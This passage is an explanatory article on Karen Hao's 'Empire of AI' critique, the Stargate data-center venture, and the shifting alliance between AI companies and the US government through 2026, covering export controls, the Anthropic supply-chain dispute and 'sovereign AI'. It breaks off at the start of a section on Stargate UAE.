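# Karen Hao on Stargate and the AI industry's alliance with governments

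## Hao's book, her idea of empire, and what Stargate is

Karen Hao is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence. Penguin Press published her book *Empire of AI* in May 2025. It is a history and critique of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and compares OpenAI and its rivals to Europe's colonial empires. In related essays and interviews, she has extended the comparison to the companies' dealings with governments, particularly Stargate. Stargate is a venture to spend up to $500 billion in the United States on data centers, the buildings full of chips on which companies train and run AI models. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. Hao argues that the AI companies and the state now use each other to expand.

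### The author and the book

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT, then reported on AI for *MIT Technology Review* and on Chinese and American technology companies for *The Wall Street Journal*. Democracy Now! introduces her as the first journalist to profile OpenAI. The profile came out in 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. OpenAI declined to cooperate on her book, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticized the book on social media. Hao worked instead from interviews with about 300 people and from internal messages and documents. *The Nation* (2025) noted in its review that she also drew on her reporting on AI developments in half a dozen countries.

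Hao compared the AI industry to colonialism before she wrote the book, in a series for *MIT Technology Review* titled "AI Colonialism". In an interview with The Intercept (2026), she said that she had set out to write about the parallels between the two, not about OpenAI. She found that she had to trace OpenAI's history to explain them, because OpenAI made the choices that tied AI to enormous amounts of data and computing. So she had her thesis before Stargate and Trump's return to office, and fitted both into it afterwards.

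The book won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction, among other prizes. According to her *Empire of AI* page, Hao co-hosts the BBC podcast *The Interface* and contributes to *The Atlantic* and the media outlet More Perfect Union.

### What makes an AI company an empire

In the prologue, which a bookseller has put online, Hao, in *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, writes that in years of reporting she found only one metaphor that captures what these companies are. Across the prologue and her interviews, an empire has these features:

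- It takes resources that belong to others. Hao means the work of writers and artists, personal data such as old Flickr albums that end up in the training of image generators, and the land, energy and water that data centers need.
- It exploits labor. Her cases include people in Kenya and Venezuela who label and filter training data for a couple of dollars a day, or sometimes for nothing.
- It controls knowledge. Most AI researchers now work for the companies or take their money, Hao argues, so the companies steer what the field studies and suppress findings that embarrass them.
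- It points to a rival, an "evil empire" that must not win. OpenAI first cast Google in this part. Silicon Valley now mostly casts China.
- It claims a civilizing mission. Colonial powers promised progress and modernity. AI companies promise an end to poverty and a cure for cancer, usually by way of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

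That makes five characteristics, though Hao often counts four. When she spoke to The Intercept in January 2026, she combined the last two into one story, in which the good empire has to finish first because humanity gets utopia if it wins and an "AI hell" if the evil empire does. Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao*, an interview that counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI among the empires, also lists four. When Hao gives five, she lists the rival and the mission separately. The content is the same either way, but the longer list is more useful for Stargate because a government can take up the argument about China without having any interest in AGI.

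In the prologue, Hao instead treats rivalry and claims of superior modernity as two separate excuses for conquest. She comes to the control of knowledge a few paragraphs later, as a consequence of the race for scale. Her example is Baidu, the Chinese search company. As it hurried to match ChatGPT, employees who were using AI to develop drugs had to suspend their research and give up their computer chips for the company's chatbot.

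Hao writes that the AI companies are "not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as the colonial powers. That is a large concession, since those powers got much of their land and labor through violence, while the companies buy, lease, hire and scrape. Her remaining argument is about distribution, that a few firms gain while a great many people who had no say bear the burden. In the Intercept interview, she adds speed as a second difference. The British Empire moved at the pace of ships, while an AI company can make dozens of decisions in an hour that reach billions of people.

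The prologue's definition of empire doesn't include an alliance with a state, so the argument about Stargate needs more than that definition. The prologue presents governments chiefly as customers who will have to rely on the empires for the technology, and as regulators who could still rein them in. Some writers have compared the book to William Dalrymple's history of the East India Company, one of many companies in history that held their power from a crown.

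### The venture

In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main backer, used the name "Stargate" for a planned supercomputer that would cost about $100 billion. The 2025 venture is a separate project with different owners, and Microsoft is only one of several technology partners. On the day the venture was announced, the two companies also loosened their contract. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new computing capacity for OpenAI, but OpenAI could go to other suppliers whenever Microsoft declined. The distinction between the two Stargates matters when reading Hao's interviews. In *Karen explores AI's role in modern imperialism* (2025), she told the Oman Observer that OpenAI had drafted plans for supercomputers of 5,000 megawatts, each of which would draw half as much power as the target for the whole 2025 venture.

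Trump presented that venture on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Altman, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank stood beside him. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, is the fourth partner. Trump said he had orchestrated the project himself, as Fortune (2025) recalled that November. That claim is doubtful, because *The Washington Post* reported three days after the ceremony that the companies had worked on the deal for months before Trump won the election. Federal help for data centers also began before he took office. Fortune (2025) noted in its newsletter the week of the ceremony that Joe Biden had signed an order days earlier to make federal sites available to private builders and speed up their permits.

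SoftBank took responsibility for Stargate's finances, with Son as chairman, and OpenAI took responsibility for its operations. Oracle is both an investor and a supplier of computing, and Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners. The partners planned to invest $100 billion at first and a total of $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI also states the goal as 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, which by Hao's figure is close to twice New York City's average demand.

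Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* describes the $500 billion as private investment in AI infrastructure. Trump offered executive orders and emergency declarations to speed construction, especially of power supply. "Private" is not quite accurate for MGX, which the Abu Dhabi state backs, but the money does not come from the US Treasury. That matters for Hao's argument. If Washington is backing Stargate, it is doing so with permits, land and prestige, not a $500 billion subsidy.

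The funding was in dispute from the first day, with Musk saying that the partners did not have the money and Altman denying this. *The Information* reported that OpenAI and SoftBank had each committed $19 billion for a 40% stake, and that Oracle and MGX would contribute smaller sums, with the rest coming from limited partners and lenders. The two largest commitments total $38 billion, less than 8% of the headline figure. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that SoftBank might put up only about a tenth of its funding as equity and borrow the rest. In April 2025, SoftBank said it expected to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. Stargate in early 2025 was therefore mostly an intention to borrow money. The benefits were less widely spread than the financing. The commentary *Stargate AI-1* highlighted the decisions that SoftBank would supply most of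 the funds and that OpenAI would get all of the computing.

### From announcement to late 2026

The first site is in Abilene, Texas, where Ellison said at the launch that ten data centers were under construction. In May 2025 JPMorgan Chase agreed to lend $2.3 billion for it. Developers including Crusoe and Blue Owl Capital build the site and lease it to Oracle, whose customer is OpenAI.

In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Stargate had not started and had raised none of the $500 billion, and blamed market uncertainty, trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware. The financed building site in Texas seems to contradict this, but the Stargate name covered more than the joint venture. The company that Trump announced, with SoftBank in charge of the money, had made little progress, while OpenAI and Oracle were using ordinary leases and loans to build under the same name.

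The plans then grew quickly. On September 23, 2025, OpenAI named five more sites: two in Texas, one each in New Mexico and Ohio, and one at an undisclosed place in the Midwest. It put planned capacity at nearly 7 GW and investment at over $400 billion across three years, and said it would secure the full 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of that year, ahead of schedule. "Secure" here means having signed commitments, not having 10 GW running. OpenAI has also used the Stargate name for projects in the United Arab Emirates and Argentina, though the partners in Argentina had signed only a letter of intent by May 2026.

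Stargate both ran into trouble and expanded in 2026. In February, press reports described a stall and a dispute involving SoftBank. In July, the Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Stargate* (2026), relayed an assessment by the industry publication Data Center Knowledge that the project faced serious risks eighteen months after its launch, and that its organizers still had to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working infrastructure. The largest single step so far followed a month later, when OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026) reported on August 17 in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. On paper, that lease alone equals the entire original target. It also suggests that SoftBank and OpenAI kept doing business, as landlord and tenant, despite their dispute.

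Construction lags well behind the contracts. The New Mexico site was still being built in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers. Epoch AI projects that at the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a yardstick. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

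This pattern of ownership complicates the word "empire". OpenAI can use an enormous amount of infrastructure but owns little of it. Developers, lenders and Oracle hold the buildings, the chips and much of the risk. Hao's argument is compatible with this, because she is interested in who directs the resources and who benefits, but the empire is then a network of companies with one very large customer at its center.

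Public consent has also become a constraint. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to listen to communities on data centres after election result* that, after the November 2026 elections, OpenAI promised to listen to communities about its data centers. The company now prefers to call the centers "compute campuses". The promise was one of a set of new commitments on data centers. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that OpenAI published these commitments together with recommendations for AI policy.

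### Stargate and Trump in the book

Hao writes in the prologue that she finished the book in January 2025, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $157 billion. The Stargate announcement came that month, so she had little time to do more than mention it. The prologue doesn't name Stargate or Trump.

A long summary of *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's website includes neither name in its account of the last chapter and the epilogue, though a summary can easily leave out a passing reference. According to the summary, chapter 18, "A Formula for Empire", closes with Altman declaring that OpenAI is confident it can build AGI and is turning to superintelligence. He did so in a blog post at the start of January 2025, about two weeks before the White House event.

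Chapter 18 contains the three-part argument that Hao would later apply to Stargate. First, a grand mission attracts talented people. Second, it attracts capital, infrastructure and political backing by making speed look necessary both for progress and for a country's survival against its rivals. Third, it is vague enough for the company to redefine whenever circumstances change. The second part describes fairly well what happened at the White House in the month she finished the book. In the epilogue, Hao adopts the researcher Ria Kalluri's test of whether an AI system concentrates or redistributes power, and applies it to knowledge, resources and influence. Here too, she treats political influence as something companies accumulate, and gives much less attention to the idea that a government might be gaining power from the companies in return.

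The paperback does not seem to have filled the gap. The US and British paperback editions of *Empire of AI* (2026) both came out on May 19, 2026. The British paperback has 496 pages, the same as the American hardback, and neither bookshop's description mentions a new chapter or afterword. The matching page count is weak evidence, since the paperback could still include a short new preface. The changes Hao has announced are to her figures and wording on water use, which she told The Intercept the next reprint would correct.

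Her case about Stargate and the Trump administration therefore has to come from her essays and interviews. The date of each one matters because she made some of these statements within months of the launch and others after a year of delays, new sites and local protest.

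## The claim that AI companies and the US government are expanding each other's power

Hao made this argument in two pieces that appeared a week apart, just after the book. One is a podcast interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, which the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press released on May 23, 2025. The other is an essay in *The New York Times* of May 30, "Silicon Valley Is at an Inflection Point". Tony (2025), in *Karen Hao*, a post on a City University of New York blog, reprinted the essay in full. Together they contain four claims:

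1. The leading AI companies are empires, each competing with the others.
2. The United States is an empire too. Hao told Hendrix that this idea is an undertone of the book that she never spells out, and that Trump's talk of taking over Greenland and Canada had made it hard to dispute.
3. The corporate empires and the state empire use each other to grow. The companies gain access to foreign governments and freedom from regulation. Washington gains "missionaries", companies it can send abroad to build relationships that extend American power. It therefore treats them as a "state asset" and wants nobody to get in their way.
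4. The public loses its say. The companies decide whose data to take and who gets privacy, and the officials who could stop them have a reason not to.

The essay makes a narrower argument than the interview, in which Hao describes the government and the AI industry trading favors. In the essay, she doesn't call the United States an empire, and she describes the government helping the companies but not the reverse. The difference becomes clear when the government and the companies fall out, as they did in 2026.

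The many readers who will reject the idea of an American empire can still accept the argument, because it requires only that a powerful state wants influence abroad and sees its AI companies as a way to get it.

### The East India Company

Hao's historical model is the British East India Company. She told Hendrix that the company began with trade that mostly benefited both sides. Trade gave it economic leverage in India, which grew into political leverage, until it could do as it liked and leave others to suffer the consequences. By then it had become an imperial power with the full backing of the British crown. Finally, the state nationalized it, and India officially became a colony. Hao said that we are "literally seeing this play out again".

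Hao has the order of events right but leaves out how the company went from having leverage to ruling. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with fortified posts. Then its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. After they also beat the Mughal emperor's forces, he granted the company the right in 1765 to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighboring provinces. The taxes paid for soldiers, who took more territory. By 1803, according to William Dalrymple, the company's army was twice the size of Britain's. The crown took over in 1858, after a major rebellion. The company had ruled large parts of India for about a century, not the "couple hundred years" that Hao mentioned.

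Unlike the East India Company, OpenAI has no charter that keeps competitors out, no soldiers and no power to tax. Congress has not given any AI company a monopoly, and Hao herself describes several rival empires. The lack of tax powers may matter most. The Company could tax the people of Bengal whether or not they wanted anything it sold, but an AI company that loses its customers and lenders has no tax revenue to replace their money.

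The comparison works better for the period before Plassey. Hao worries in the interview that OpenAI is entrenching its data centers and its approach so deeply that nobody can unwind them, and a government that depends on a company's infrastructure has given that company leverage. But when the East India Company was close to bankruptcy in 1773, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and took more control over its affairs in return. In 1858 the British state took over its territories. If AI companies followed the same course, the government would end up in control.

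Nothing so drastic has happened to an American AI company. The nearest case is Intel, a struggling chipmaker. The American Prospect's opinion piece *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) describes how Intel's chief executive gave the government a 10 percent stake by converting subsidies into shares.

Reviewers said little about the alliance with Washington, which is unsurprising because it is only an undertone of the book. Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and former White House official, called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley" in *The New York Times*. He was praising the reporting, not necessarily endorsing the word "empire". In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review in *The Nation*, Deck (2025) found the imperial claim compelling but wrote that it often recedes into the background while Hao returns to intrigue at OpenAI's offices. Deck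 thought Hao was strongest when reporting on particular people and places. Hao's argument about the alliance lacks that strength because it rests mostly on public events and her interpretation of them.

Altman's public reaction didn't address the comparison. In spring 2025 he posted on X that OpenAI had cooperated with only two of the upcoming books about it, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, and complained that some people were intent on twisting things. He didn't name a third book, but Hao replied that the unnamed one was hers.

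### What the industry got from Washington

Hao told Democracy Now! in May 2025 that Altman started preparing for a change of government before the 2024 election. He had a particular reason to worry because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him and was suing it, had become one of Trump's closest allies. In Hao's view, Altman "cleverly orchestrated" the Stargate announcement. At the ceremony, he told Trump, "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President". Hao found the event strange because the money was private.

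That weakens her own claim of state backing. Altman and Trump each gained prestige from the event, but that is much less than a royal charter. The trip to the Gulf that May is better evidence for her claim. Altman joined Trump and other executives there and struck a deal to build data centers in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI would have found harder to get without the president.

In the *Times* essay, Hao also points out that Trump had made David Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, his AI czar and had empowered Musk to cut through the government. Musk's last day in that job was the day the essay appeared, and within a week he and Trump were insulting each other in public. Sacks was still Trump's AI adviser in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The appointments gave investors and executives access to the president,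 but not all of them wanted the same thing. Musk, for example, was furious that the Abu Dhabi deal went to OpenAI without him.

Hao's most testable evidence concerned preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have prohibited states from regulating AI for ten years. Hao wrote that if the Senate agreed, Silicon Valley's "impunity will be enshrined in law", which would cement the companies' status as empires. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it. Still, Hao had named the event that would confirm her argument, and a Senate controlled by Trump's party prevented it.

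Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order couldn't void those laws itself, because a president doesn't have that power. Hao told The Intercept in January 2026 that the order was "trying to neuter" state regulation. Her wording was more careful than that of Democracy Now!, which described it as an order to bar states from regulating AI when introducing a rebroadcast of its interview with her.

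Democracy Now! added that soon after the signing, the president's family company, Trump Media & Technology, announced a $6 billion merger with a firm that plans a nuclear fusion plant to power AI projects. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but it suggests a motive missing from Hao's account of two empires, namely that the president's family may profit from the buildout.

Allowing data centers on federal land is an older policy, and Hao told The Intercept that both the Biden and the Trump administrations had done so. Biden's order of January 2025 directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites to developers, who would pay the costs and bring enough clean power to match their demand. In July 2025 Trump replaced it with an order that dropped the clean-power condition, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The policy is good evidence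 for Hao's larger claim that the American state regards AI companies as an asset, since two presidents who agreed on very little both offered the industry public land. For the same reason, it is poor evidence of a special bargain between Trump and Altman.

### The backstop dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to help finance its chips. A backstop of this kind is a loan guarantee, in which the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. Lenders therefore accept a lower interest rate, and taxpayers take on the risk.

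Friar withdrew the word within hours. The next day Altman wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. Sacks, the supposed ally in the White House, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

OpenAI had, however, asked for other help nine days before Friar spoke. In an October 27 letter to the White House science office, it asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, AI server makers and power grid equipment. It also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman's denial was consistent with the letter, since he distinguished guarantees for American chip factories, which he favored, from guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers.

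The distinction is less comforting for taxpayers, because a tax credit costs the government money even when everything goes well, while a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails. On $100 billion of qualifying investment, a 35 percent credit would come to $35 billion. Much of this would go first to the companies that own the buildings and chips, such as Oracle, and reach OpenAI through lower rents. The episode supports Hao's claim that OpenAI seeks to use the state, but it also shows that the state can refuse, at least when the request is as unpopular as a bailout.

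### The conflict with Anthropic

The government's treatment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the companies Hao counts as an empire, is the most serious objection to the one-way version of her argument. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government had previously reserved that label for companies such as China's Huawei, according to The American Prospect. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Altman then announced a Pentagon deal for classified work and accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording that Anthropic had refused.

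In June the Commerce Department went further, using export-control powers on contested legal grounds to make Anthropic shut down its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide three days after their launch. They stayed offline for 18 days. The department relented after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity, but it reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The American Prospect concluded that Anthropic, the administration's most defiant critic in the industry, had become a model collaborator because it had no choice.

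Courts have so far disagreed about the Pentagon's label, which rests on two separate legal powers. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

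Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, warning that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

This record is hard to reconcile with what Hao said in the summer of 2025. In a conversation excerpted in Broligarchy's *ImperialAI*, she called the AI companies "the apex predator" and said that no other entity could still hold them accountable. A government that can take a company's best products off the market within three days can clearly hold that company accountable.

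Alpert (2026) offered a different reading a month before the Pentagon acted, in *Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it*. Alpert, who worked in the Biden administration, compares American technology companies to Tencent and Alibaba, which prosper by serving the Chinese state's plans in return for contracts and protection. On this reading, the industry is becoming the state's tool. Its executives, in this view, are betting that closeness to the government is the only safe business model left, and that the political order they have joined will last long enough for them to benefit.

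Hao's claims in her interview with Hendrix fit the Anthropic affair better than her essay does, because a government that regards companies as state assets can be expected to punish one that refuses to serve. The affair also did not restore the public's say. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons without any voter or legislature asking it to, and a rival AI company gained from the punishment.

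### "Fused with the state"

On May 21, 2026, Trump abruptly called off a ceremony at which he was expected to sign an order on AI regulation. Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly warned him against it. The next day, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Resist List*, Hao said that powerful tech billionaires "have fused with the state" and were trying to override what people want. She cited recent polling in which 80 percent of Americans were concerned about AI. She also said there had been some momentum toward federal regulation until the billionaires stopped it.

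They had delayed the order for twelve days when Trump signed it on June 2. It asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called this a fundamental shift from a hands-off policy. Sharing is voluntary, however, and the lobbying may have had some effect. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order*, noted that Trump signed in private and quoted a CNBC reporter who found the text slightly weaker than expected. In practice, "voluntary" was a loose term. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI complied when the government asked it to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

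Better evidence for Hao's phrase came four months after she used it, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on September 29. The one-page text lists four layers of safety controls, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding". As Basu put it, the accord made industry self-regulation the US government's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, though its text leaves room for later laws.

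Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the Trump AI accord. It grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, administration officials helped with the wording, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. The accord sets no penalties or timeline. A company executive took the lead in writing the rules for his own industry, and the president put his name to them. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" in official usage with "Super Intelligence", a term that Hao regards as marketing.

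Even so, "fused" is too strong a word for the events of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither signed it. A stricter plan, a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for the leading AI developers, has also made little progress, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hao's earlier wording, that companies and government are "trying to use one another", fits better because it leaves room for them to disagree or separate.

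Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, makes a case much like Hao's from the socialist left. Hart-Landsberg says the billionaires have won tax cuts, subsidies for chipmakers and data centers, and favorable trade policies, and quotes Axios on Trump's "all-in alliance" with them. The essay dates from September, before Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections. The White House then canceled a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Huang, as Rowe (2026) reported on November 6 in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*.

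## National-interest rhetoric and the sovereignty of other countries

Hao argues that AI companies talk about China when they want something from Washington. In a June 2025 interview with The Diplomat, Kuo's *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, she said that OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley had found that mentioning China was the best way to remove political and regulatory obstacles, and that under any scrutiny "Sam Altman will wave the China card". This lobbying argument casts China as the "evil empire" Hao describes in her book.

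Hao's main example is Altman's July 2024 essay in *The Washington Post*, "Who will control the future of AI?" Altman wrote that the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian version, with no third option. He asked for better security at AI companies, far more data centers and power plants, clear export rules and new international institutions. The essay supports only half of Hao's claim, because Altman used the fear of China to ask for infrastructure but not to ask for deregulation. He even raised the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

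OpenAI's statements in 2025 fit the claim much better. In March it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones couldn't. In May, Altman testified at a Senate hearing on "Winning the AI race" (Axios, *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025). He said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead, although two years earlier he had proposed to the Senate that the government license powerful models.

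Hao also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that companies in democracies must have better models than China's if democracies are to prevail. Amodei is an awkward example for her claim about escaping regulation. He was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, which help Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors, but not for lighter rules at home. That June he wrote in *The New York Times* against the ten-year ban on state AI laws, the industry's biggest attempt to escape regulation.

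### Export controls

U.S. export controls restrict foreign sales of the advanced chips that train AI models. In her May 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, Hao said that Washington had adopted the controls on Silicon Valley's recommendation, and that the other half of the recommendation was "don't regulate us at all". She thinks the controls failed to achieve even their own goal, because Chinese researchers learned to do more with fewer chips.

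Hao's account of where the controls came from is partly true. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the national commission that in 2021 recommended tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. But the industry was never united behind the policy. Nvidia, the largest company opposed to the controls, loses sales because of them and has fought them. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure, and that December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Like the companies that wanted the controls, Nvidia appealed to the rivalry with China, arguing that the world should run on American chips rather than Huawei's.

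Hao told Kuo that the industry also used China to change which dangers Washington worried about. In 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum, which promotes research on the risks of the most advanced models and advises policymakers about them. Hao said its warnings about biological weapons and models that escape human control drew attention away from copyright, labor and the environment. She said the warnings worked because Washington was already anxious about China getting the technology. She called the future risks "completely theoretical", but the safety failures that led to Trump's accord with the companies in September 2026 have made that description less credible. Her point about attention has held up better, since the accord covers safety controls, not the harms she listed.

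### Democratic AI and "techno-authoritarians"

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments help with building data centers on their own soil, a version of ChatGPT customized for their citizens and a fund for local startups. Echoing Altman's choice between two kinds of AI, OpenAI describes the program as a way for governments to build on "democratic AI rails" instead of authoritarian ones, in coordination with the US government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Axios that the world was "going to have to choose".

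OpenAI puts US interests first more directly in a separate document on the program's security, which lists three principles: to extend and maintain "our technology leadership", to build an international coalition for US-built democratic AI, and to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. A government can get a good deal by joining, but the program is designed to keep the United States ahead of other countries.

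Hao replies that the companies are themselves "techno-authoritarian", a term she takes from an editor at *The Atlantic*. She says they don't ask the public how to develop AI, what data to train it on or where to put data centers. As an example, she said Meta had "recently" entered New Mexico through a shell company named Greater Kudu LLC and revealed itself after the deal closed. The shell company was real, but it dates from 2016, when Meta was still called Facebook and was building data centers for social media.

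Taken literally, the charge would apply to nearly every business. No carmaker lets the public vote on its engines, and democracies control carmakers through laws. Hao's reply is convincing when an AI company also tries to block such laws. OpenAI did this in its March 2025 request, where it presented relief from state legislation as part of a contest between democracy and autocracy.

### Whether the rivalry is real, and what it would justify

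Hao told Democracy Now! that China is the only real rival to Silicon Valley in AI talent, investment and infrastructure. OpenAI's policy paper *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025) makes much the same point about electricity, noting that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in the previous year and expected ten more to come online in 2025. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race" (July 2025), treats the contest as one for global dominance. It says that if the United States doesn't supply its allies with AI, they will turn to its rivals.

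OpenAI and the White House both have reasons to emphasize the threat. Outside analysts also take it seriously, though not all of them are neutral. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that has received millions of dollars from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), calls the contest a "compute marathon". Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that the country with the most computing power will lead, so the United States needs partners abroad to outbuild China. This conclusion depends on more computing reliably producing better AI, which Hao disputes.

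Wang (2025), writing from the Chinese side of the rivalry at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*. Wang considers talk of a new space race somewhat exaggerated but the competition undeniable. The study also supports Hao's argument, because it finds that governments invest more in AI when their leaders perceive a sharper rivalry, and that once leaders agree on the threat, AI policy often moves outside ordinary government routines. A company that wants public help therefore gains from making the rivalry look as sharp as possible, even when the rivalry is real.

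Whether the threat justifies what the companies ask for depends on the request:

- **Power plants and grid connections.** The link is direct. If China is building reactors quickly and computing power decides the contest, slow permits are a handicap. It doesn't follow that a particular town should have to accept a particular site.
- **Training on copyrighted work.** A Chinese company that ignores copyright does save money. But the United States could let its companies use the work and still make them pay for it, so the rivalry is an argument for access and not for free access.
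- **Freedom from state laws.** Here the link is weakest. Complying with fifty sets of rules costs money, but many of the rules concern matters such as children's use of chatbots, which have little to do with national security. China also regulates its own industry. Since 2023 it has required companies to submit many public chatbots for security assessment and registration, partly to censor them.

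The security argument can also justify more regulation, as the Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's models showed.

### What sovereignty means

"Sovereign AI" is the usual name for what OpenAI for Countries offers, but people use the phrase for at least three things. The narrowest is jurisdiction over data, meaning that a country's records stay on servers inside its borders, under its own courts and laws. A broader meaning is control of the technology, including the chips, buildings and models, and the ability to keep them running if a foreign government objects. Hao stresses a third, a people's right to decide what happens to its own resources. She told Democracy Now! that data, land, schools and hospitals belong to the people who create, live on or use them. Her model is the water activists in Chile who held up a Google data center for years because they saw no benefit in it for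 their community.

A government can store every record within the country and own every chip, and still take a village's water without asking the people who live there.

OpenAI promises other countries jurisdiction over their data, but even that jurisdiction is incomplete. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, raised this objection in June 2025 in the Financial Times article *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or subpoena can make American technology companies hand over data they store in other countries. Schaake calls this a "critical backdoor", which overstates it, because the law gives investigators a legal power, not secret access to the machines. Still, in June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee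 that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

Schaake's larger worry is that Washington could switch off other countries' AI, which she wrote would give it enormous leverage. As a precedent, she cited Ukraine, which lost access to an American company's satellite images in March 2025 while Trump was pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 is a closer precedent, because foreign customers also lost access to the models. Few of them are likely to have depended on such new models, but a government planning to run its hospitals or tax office on an American model now knows that Washington can have it withdrawn.

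### Stargate UAE

The UAE was the first country to sign up. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the project both the first international deployment of Stargate and the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries. Trump and the Emirati president had unveiled the larger campus around it in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The roles are divided as follows:

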